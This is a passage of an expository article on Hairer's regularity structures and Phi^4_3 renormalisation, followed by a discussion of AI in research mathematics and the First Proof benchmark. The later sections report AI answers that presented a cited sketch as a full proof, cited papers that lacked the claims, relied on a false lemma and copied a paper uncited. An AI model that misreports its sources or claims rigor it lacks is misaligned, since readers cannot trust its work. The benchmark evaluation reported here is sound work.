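Bailleul (2025) points out in *Five lectures on regularity structures and SPDEs* that probability enters only in building the model. The rest is deterministic, as it was for the KPZ equation, and works for any model. Bailleul and Hoshino (2020) note in *A tourist's guide to regularity structures and singular stochastic PDEs* that this deterministic part also automatically transfers estimates for the probability of rare events from the model to the solution.

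### Renormalising the model

The remaining task is to build a model for white noise. Models built by smoothing the noise at scale ε and multiplying as usual do not converge as ε tends to zero. One obstacle is Ψ², whose mean is the integral of the square of the heat kernel, the function that describes how a push at a single point spreads. The kernel grows like |z|⁻³ near the origin, so its square grows like |z|⁻⁶. Space-time scales here as if it had five dimensions, so the integral diverges like 1/ε. The mean of Ψ²I(Ψ²) contains another divergence, which grows like log(1/ε), because it involves a function that grows like |z|⁻⁵ and only just fails to have a finite integral in five dimensions.

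Hairer subtracts both means by changing the model's multiplication table. With C₁ for the mean of Ψ² and C₂ for the logarithmic one, he replaces

- Ψ² with Ψ² − C₁, and Ψ³ with Ψ³ − 3C₁Ψ;
- Ψ²I(Ψ²) with Ψ²I(Ψ²) − C₂, and Ψ²I(Ψ³) with Ψ²I(Ψ³) − 3C₂Ψ,

with the C₁ subtractions also applying inside the longer symbols. These models do converge. To find out which equation the solution now satisfies, expand −Φ³. It contains

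−Ψ³ − 3uΨ² + 3Ψ²I(Ψ³) + 9uΨ²I(Ψ²),

so the subtractions contribute (3C₁ − 9C₂)(Ψ + u). To the order that matters, Ψ + u is Φ itself. The smoothed solution therefore satisfies

∂ₜΦ_ε = ΔΦ_ε − Φ_ε³ + (3C₁ − 9C₂)Φ_ε + ξ_ε.

The coefficient of the new term has the form a/ε + b log ε + c, where a and c depend on how one smooths the noise but b does not. With a suitable choice of c, Φ_ε converges in probability to a limit that does not depend on the smoothing.

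Unlike the constant subtracted from the KPZ equation, this counterterm is proportional to Φ and changes the dynamics by offsetting the damping from −Φ³. That damping becomes overwhelming as the noise gets rougher. Chandra and Weber report that in two space dimensions, the smoothed solutions without a counterterm converge to zero from any starting state.

Adding a finite amount to the counterterm gives a different limit, and the original equation doesn't determine which limit is right, so Bailleul and Hoshino regard the whole family of limits as the solution. Hairer compares this to ordinary stochastic differential equations, whose solutions also depend on whether one uses Itô's integral or Stratonovich's.

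### What the theory does not provide

Regularity structures do not cover critical equations, such as the Φ⁴ model in four dimensions. This is probably not a weakness of the method, since Hairer expected only a Gaussian version of that model to exist, in which the cubic term has no real effect.

The theory also guarantees a solution only up to some random positive time, because repeated substitution does not rule out Φ becoming infinite. Proving that a solution exists for all time takes a separate argument that uses a special feature of the equation, as Hairer did for KPZ with the Cole-Hopf solution. In 2017 Chandra and Weber described behaviour at large scales as mostly beyond the theory, although large scales are where experiments have confirmed these equations as models of physical systems.

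### Reception and later work

Early readers admired the theory but found it daunting. Lorenzo Zambotti, a mathematician in Paris, compared the 180-page paper to *The Lord of the Rings*. David Kelly, Hairer's former student, told Quanta Magazine that everyone knew it was brilliant but was "also quite scared of it". Jeremy Quastel of the University of Toronto worried that it would not have the impact it deserved, because even the simplest way of dealing with such problems was "just too difficult to be popularizable".

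Quastel was soon using it himself. Hairer and Quastel (2015), in *A class of growth models rescaling to KPZ*, studied interfaces whose growth depends on the slope through any even polynomial F:

∂ₜh = ∂ₓ²h + √ε F(∂ₓh) + η,

where η is a smooth random force. Viewed at distances of order 1/ε and times of order 1/ε², and after subtracting a steady drift, the interface converges to a solution of the KPZ equation. The surprise is the coefficient λ of the squared slope. One would expect ½F″(0), the quadratic coefficient of F, but the answer is the average of ½F″ over a normal distribution with the variance C₀ of the small-scale slope. For F(s) = s⁴, which has no quadratic term, this gives λ = 6C₀ and not zero. Earlier proofs of convergence to KPZ had relied on the Cole-Hopf transform, which the new method avoids. At that time it worked only on a finite interval.

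In 2014 Hairer had no general procedure for renormalisation, so he worked out the renormalisation separately for Φ⁴₃ and for a version of the parabolic Anderson model, which describes heat spreading through a random medium. According to Bailleul and Hoshino, three later works supplied the general procedure. Bruned, Hairer and Zambotti found the algebra behind the subtractions for a large class of equations. Chandra and Hairer proved that the renormalised models converge, and Bruned, Chandra, Chevyrev and Hairer determined which counterterms appear in the equation. Together with the 2014 paper, these results form what Bailleul and Hoshino call a "black box" for solving subcritical equations over short times.

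A black box partly addresses Quastel's worry, because people can apply the theorems without mastering the proofs. But the 2014 paper and the two works with Bruned total 437 pages, and simplifying the proofs became a line of research. Caravenna and Zambotti restated the reconstruction theorem in terms of ordinary distributions, with no symbols or models. They start from one distribution for each point and a single condition on how closely neighbouring distributions must agree. *Hairer's multilevel Schauder estimates without Regularity Structures* (2023), by Lucas Broux, Caravenna and Zambotti, did the same for the heat-equation step. Chandra and Hairer's convergence proof had required a deep analysis of Feynman graphs, the diagrams physicists use to organise integrals. Hairer and Steele later found a proof by induction that avoids these graphs, which Bailleul considers much more accessible.

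Bailleul's notes from December 2025 prove the reconstruction theorem in about a page, using the heat kernel instead of wavelets. He refers readers elsewhere for the full proof of the main existence theorem because it would not fit into five lectures. Quastel was right that the theory is hard, but other specialists have taken it up and confirmed a version of Hairer's conjecture about magnets. Grazieschi, Matetski and Weber developed the probabilistic estimates in *Martingale-driven integrals and singular SPDEs* (2023). Their companion paper proves that the three-dimensional Ising-Kac model, which describes a magnet with long-range interactions, converges to Φ⁴₃ near its critical temperature.

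*Paracontrolled distributions and singular PDEs* (Gubinelli, Imkeller and Perkowski, 2012) introduced an alternative that needs less machinery. The method splits a product according to the frequencies of its factors. Only the part in which both factors oscillate at similar rates can be undefined. To define it, the method relies, as Hairer's does, on the solution's resemblance to an explicit function of the noise. It solved the two-dimensional parabolic Anderson model before Hairer's paper appeared, and Catellier and Chouk soon applied it to Φ⁴₃. In 2017, Chandra and Weber judged the Φ⁴₃ result essentially equivalent to Hairer's and the route to it arguably simpler, but they thought regularity structures were worth the extra machinery for more complicated problems. Their example was approximating the heat equation with noise that multiplies the solution, which paracontrolled distributions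 then seemed unable to handle.

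## Hairer on AI and research mathematics

Hairer discussed AI in *Martin Hairer at ISAAC 2025*, an interview published by Nazarbayev University, which hosted him in Astana, Kazakhstan, for a congress on mathematical analysis. He argued that AI systems do not create new ideas, because they take what is already on the internet and look for the most plausible answer. When asked who worked on a famous problem, they may list a reference that does not exist but looks as plausible as the rest. He called AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, fantastic work, but said it provides no real understanding. He was similarly bothered that people trust their lives to self-driving cars, which may work 99.99% of the time without anyone knowing why, and said "mathematicians are unhappy with that". He doesn't mind his students using AI, but he examines them orally, without it.

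By the time the New York Times interviewed him for an article of 7 February 2026, his claim about new ideas had become more cautious. The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, a reprint of the article, begins with an email in which a high school student asked Hairer whether mathematics would lose part of its magic if a machine became much better than people at solving problems. Hairer replied that mathematics is "actually quite 'safe'". He said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had become good at made-up problems, but he had not seen a plausible example of one producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". In Astana he had argued from how the technology works, but now he was reporting what he had seen so far, which a single good example could change.

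He also complained that the models' proofs gave a lot of detail on the easy parts and very little on the crux, like a weak undergraduate who knows how an argument starts and ends but not how to connect the two, and at some point writes "and therefore" and hopes. The models always sounded confident, so it took a lot of effort to find out whether an answer was right. He found this "intellectually painful" and said he would really like a model he could trust.

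In June he told the Washington Post that "of course, everybody's impressed". A month earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be the same distance apart. Hairer's complaint about trust had not changed, though. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), he says that AI still gets some things wrong, that its proofs are hard to check, and that it "somehow doesn't write in an honest way". He does not repeat his claim about new ideas in the article.

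### First Proof

Hairer made the February remarks while discussing First Proof, a test of AI systems he had written with ten other mathematicians. They thought existing tests did not resemble research. Many used contest problems, or problems whose answer is a number that a computer can mark, whereas a research question usually needs a proof that an expert has to read. AI systems are also very good at searching the literature, which makes it hard to tell whether a system has solved a problem or found an existing solution.

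*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore used ten questions from its authors' own research. Each question had already been solved by one of the authors, with an unpublished proof of about five pages or less. They posted the questions on 5 February 2026 with the answers encrypted, and released the answers on 13 February. Anyone could try the questions in the meantime, and the AI systems could search the internet. The project had no funding, and none of the authors worked for an AI company.

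First Proof tested only the last stage of research, proving the answer to a question that is already precise. Abouzaid and colleagues chose this stage because it is the easiest to measure, but they say that most of the important work comes earlier, in finding the right question and a framework for answering it. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which relied on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's new kind of dynamics. So a perfect score would not have shown that AI can develop a theory like regularity structures, although a single proof can contain a new idea.

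### Hairer's question

Hairer asked whether the Φ⁴₃ measure μ on the three-dimensional torus is equivalent to its shift by a fixed smooth function ψ that is not identically zero. The measure μ is the probability distribution that the dynamical Φ⁴₃ model preserves. If u is drawn at random from μ, the shifted measure is the distribution of u + ψ. Two measures are equivalent if exactly the same events have probability zero under both.

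The answer is yes for the free field, the Gaussian measure that belongs to the model without its cubic term. It is also yes for the Φ⁴ measure in two dimensions, because that measure is equivalent to the free field. This argument fails in three dimensions, where μ and the free field are mutually singular, meaning that some event has probability one under μ and zero under the free field. The answer for μ could still have been yes. It is hard to guess because, if one allows fractional dimensions, three is exactly the borderline between the two answers.

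Hairer and his co-author Jacopo Peroni prove that the answer is no, and that μ and the shifted measure are mutually singular for every such ψ. They start with a tempting calculation. Formally, μ has a density proportional to

exp(−∫ (½|∇Φ|² + ¼Φ⁴ − ½CΦ²) dx), with C = 3c₁ − 9c₂,

where C has the same form as the counterterm in the dynamical equation. Shifting by ψ changes the exponent, and one of the new terms is

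½ψ²(3Φ² − C) = (3/2)ψ²(Φ² − c₁) + (9/2)c₂ψ².

The first part on the right is fairly harmless, but c₂ diverges logarithmically, so the ratio of the two densities does not seem to exist. This is not yet a proof, because measures can converge even when their densities do not. For example, densities on [0, 1] proportional to exp(−n cos(nx)) oscillate more and more wildly as n grows, but the distributions converge to the uniform distribution.

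The proof instead uses a test that tells the two measures apart. Keep only the waves in u with frequency up to N, call the result u_N, and average

u_N³ − (3c_N − 9c_{N,2})u_N

against ψ. Here c_N is the mean square of the free field with the same cut-off, and c_{N,2} grows at least as fast as log N. If u comes from μ, the average grows more slowly than (log N)^γ for every γ above ½. If one uses u + ψ instead, the average gains a term 9c_{N,2}∫ψ², which grows at least as fast as log N, plus terms that stay bounded. Now choose γ between ½ and 1, divide by (log N)^γ, and let N run through the powers of two. The limit is zero for u and infinite for u + ψ, so the test separates the measures with probability one.

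This question was less secret than the others. Hairer had once posted a note with a very short proof sketch on his homepage, and according to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, an archived copy existed. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found the note and cited it as a detailed proof, although the prompt had asked for a complete and rigorous answer. Other attempts started from the false assumption that μ is equivalent to the free field, and correctly deduced from it that the answer to Hairer's question is yes. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026), an outside attempt with AI assistance, also answered yes and listed the question as closed.

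### How the AI systems scored

The First Proof team ran its own tests on 4 and 5 February, with ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Each system had to answer without any follow-up from a person. Howlett reports that the systems produced correct proofs for two of the ten questions, the ninth and the tenth.

Outside attempts did better, but they are harder to interpret. OpenAI spent a week on the questions using its newest internal models, with feedback from human experts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six of the ten answers were probably correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of those six. In June Lauren Williams, a member of the First Proof team, told Johnson that AI had solved about six to eight of the questions, though nobody had formally graded the answers. Neither Howlett nor Johnson says which questions these counts include,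 so it is unclear from their accounts whether any later system solved Hairer's.

The second round, in June, used ten new questions and stricter rules. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran every system themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Hairer was not an author this time and did not contribute a question. One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses (programs that call public models many times) built by academic teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, at UCLA and at Princeton. Thirty mathematicians refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten questions received at least one passing answer, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

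The score of seven combines the results of four systems, so a mathematician shouldn't expect it from any one of them. No system made substantial progress on a question in metric geometry from Larry Guth of MIT. ChatGPT's answers to all ten questions cost $117, while those from the UCLA harness cost $4,799. However, several strong public models had failed on all ten questions in half-hour trials in April, so longer runs and better systems made a real difference within about a month.

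### New ideas

It can be hard to tell whether an idea is new. Tamara Kolda contributed the tenth question in the first round, which asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. The best AI answer was faster than her own and used an insight she had missed, though it seemed obvious in hindsight. When she searched for the main idea, she found it in an older paper. This fits Hairer's description in Astana of a system that draws on existing knowledge, but Kolda still found the answer useful and planned to borrow from it.

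A result from the second round is harder to explain in this way, and it comes from Hairer's own field. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti asked about the equation

∂ₜu = ½∂ₓ²u + δ₀(u) + ξ

on an interval, with u equal to zero at both ends. The term δ₀(u) is an infinitely concentrated push that acts only where u is zero. Does the equation have at most one invariant measure? The three had proved that it does, in four to five weeks of work. They used methods based on the asymptotic strong Feller property, which Hairer and Mattingly had introduced for the randomly stirred fluid, because the push is too irregular for the classical methods. One AI system also proved uniqueness, by a different and novel route that impressed the referees.

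The best counterexample to Hairer's claim so far came on 6 October, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a formal version that a computer can check. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is a very clear example of a new idea, and it refutes what Hairer said in Astana. His February statement may well have been accurate at the time, but it no longer fits the evidence.

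On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, had remained unproved by any known method for more than 160 years, so the proof very likely needed something new. The proof is weaker evidence on this point than the Unique Games proof, because a person also worked on it and because a problem can be very hard without requiring a new concept.

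In both cases a mathematician had stated the problem long before. Neither proof bears on whether AI can do what Hairer did with regularity structures, which was to decide what should count as a solution to an ill-defined equation and then build a theory around that definition. The part of his claim about new concepts therefore remains open, although it is now much narrower than "AI does not create new ideas".

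### Trust

The second-round referees largely agreed with Hairer about how AI systems write. They found that the answers often explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or papers that did not contain the claim. One rejected answer to a probability question relied on a false lemma that it presented as a consequence of published work. Several answers to a geometry question closely followed a paper by Richard Schwartz without citing it, in places line by line and with the same diagram labels. Abouzaid and colleagues say they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism.

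Some of these answers still passed, because the grading rules gave any correct and comprehensible answer at least "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. The score of seven out of ten is therefore compatible with Hairer's complaint in June that AI does not write honestly. There were exceptions, such as ChatGPT's answer to a question in computability theory, which the referees thought was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human solution, though it left out important citations.

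Formal proofs address a different part of his complaint. The proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis both come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but this takes much less work than checking the proof, so it no longer takes a lot of effort to be sure that results like these are right.

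However, a Lean proof does little to help a reader understand why the result is true. Reading the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis at one line per second would take more than six months without a break. Hairer objected that AlphaFold works without providing understanding, and a proof nobody can follow has the same defect. Most AI answers to research questions, including all those the First Proof referees graded, also have no formal version, so his complaint applies to them unchanged.

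### Is mathematics "safe"?

Hairer's reassurance to the student depended on his claim about new ideas, so it is weaker now than it was in February. Mathematics may still be safe as a profession for other reasons, but several leading mathematicians doubt it. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, worries that the field is in jeopardy, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

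On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration on AI in mathematics. It appeared three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the three-dimensional version of the fluid equations that Hairer and Mattingly had studied. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, introduces the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but object that AI companies and mathematicians want different things. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, summarises their argument that mathematics exists to advance people's "conceptual understanding and insight" as well as to solve problems, and that the mass production of AI proofs endangers the human culture that does this.

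More than 7,000 people signed the Fields medallists' letter within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to seem less convincing over time. He points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign. His *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) begins with his attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, which failed but taught him a lot.

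Others expect the work to change without disappearing. Ben Green of Oxford told a Royal Society meeting that mathematics could enter a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat" (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, 2026). In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) adopt Tao's description of a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Journals, prizes and doctoral programmes developed to reward proofs because proofs were rare. If proofs are now easy to produce, Brune and van Erven argue, imagination becomes the bottleneck, and people should remain responsible for understanding results and judging their value.

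This is close to Hairer's reason for calling mathematics safe, but it is less reassuring to the student than his reply was. A doctoral student usually learns by proving small, well-defined statements, and Howlett described the First Proof questions as the kind one might give a talented graduate student. AI systems can now prove many such statements. Mathematics could still need people with new ideas but lose much of the work through which they learn to have them.
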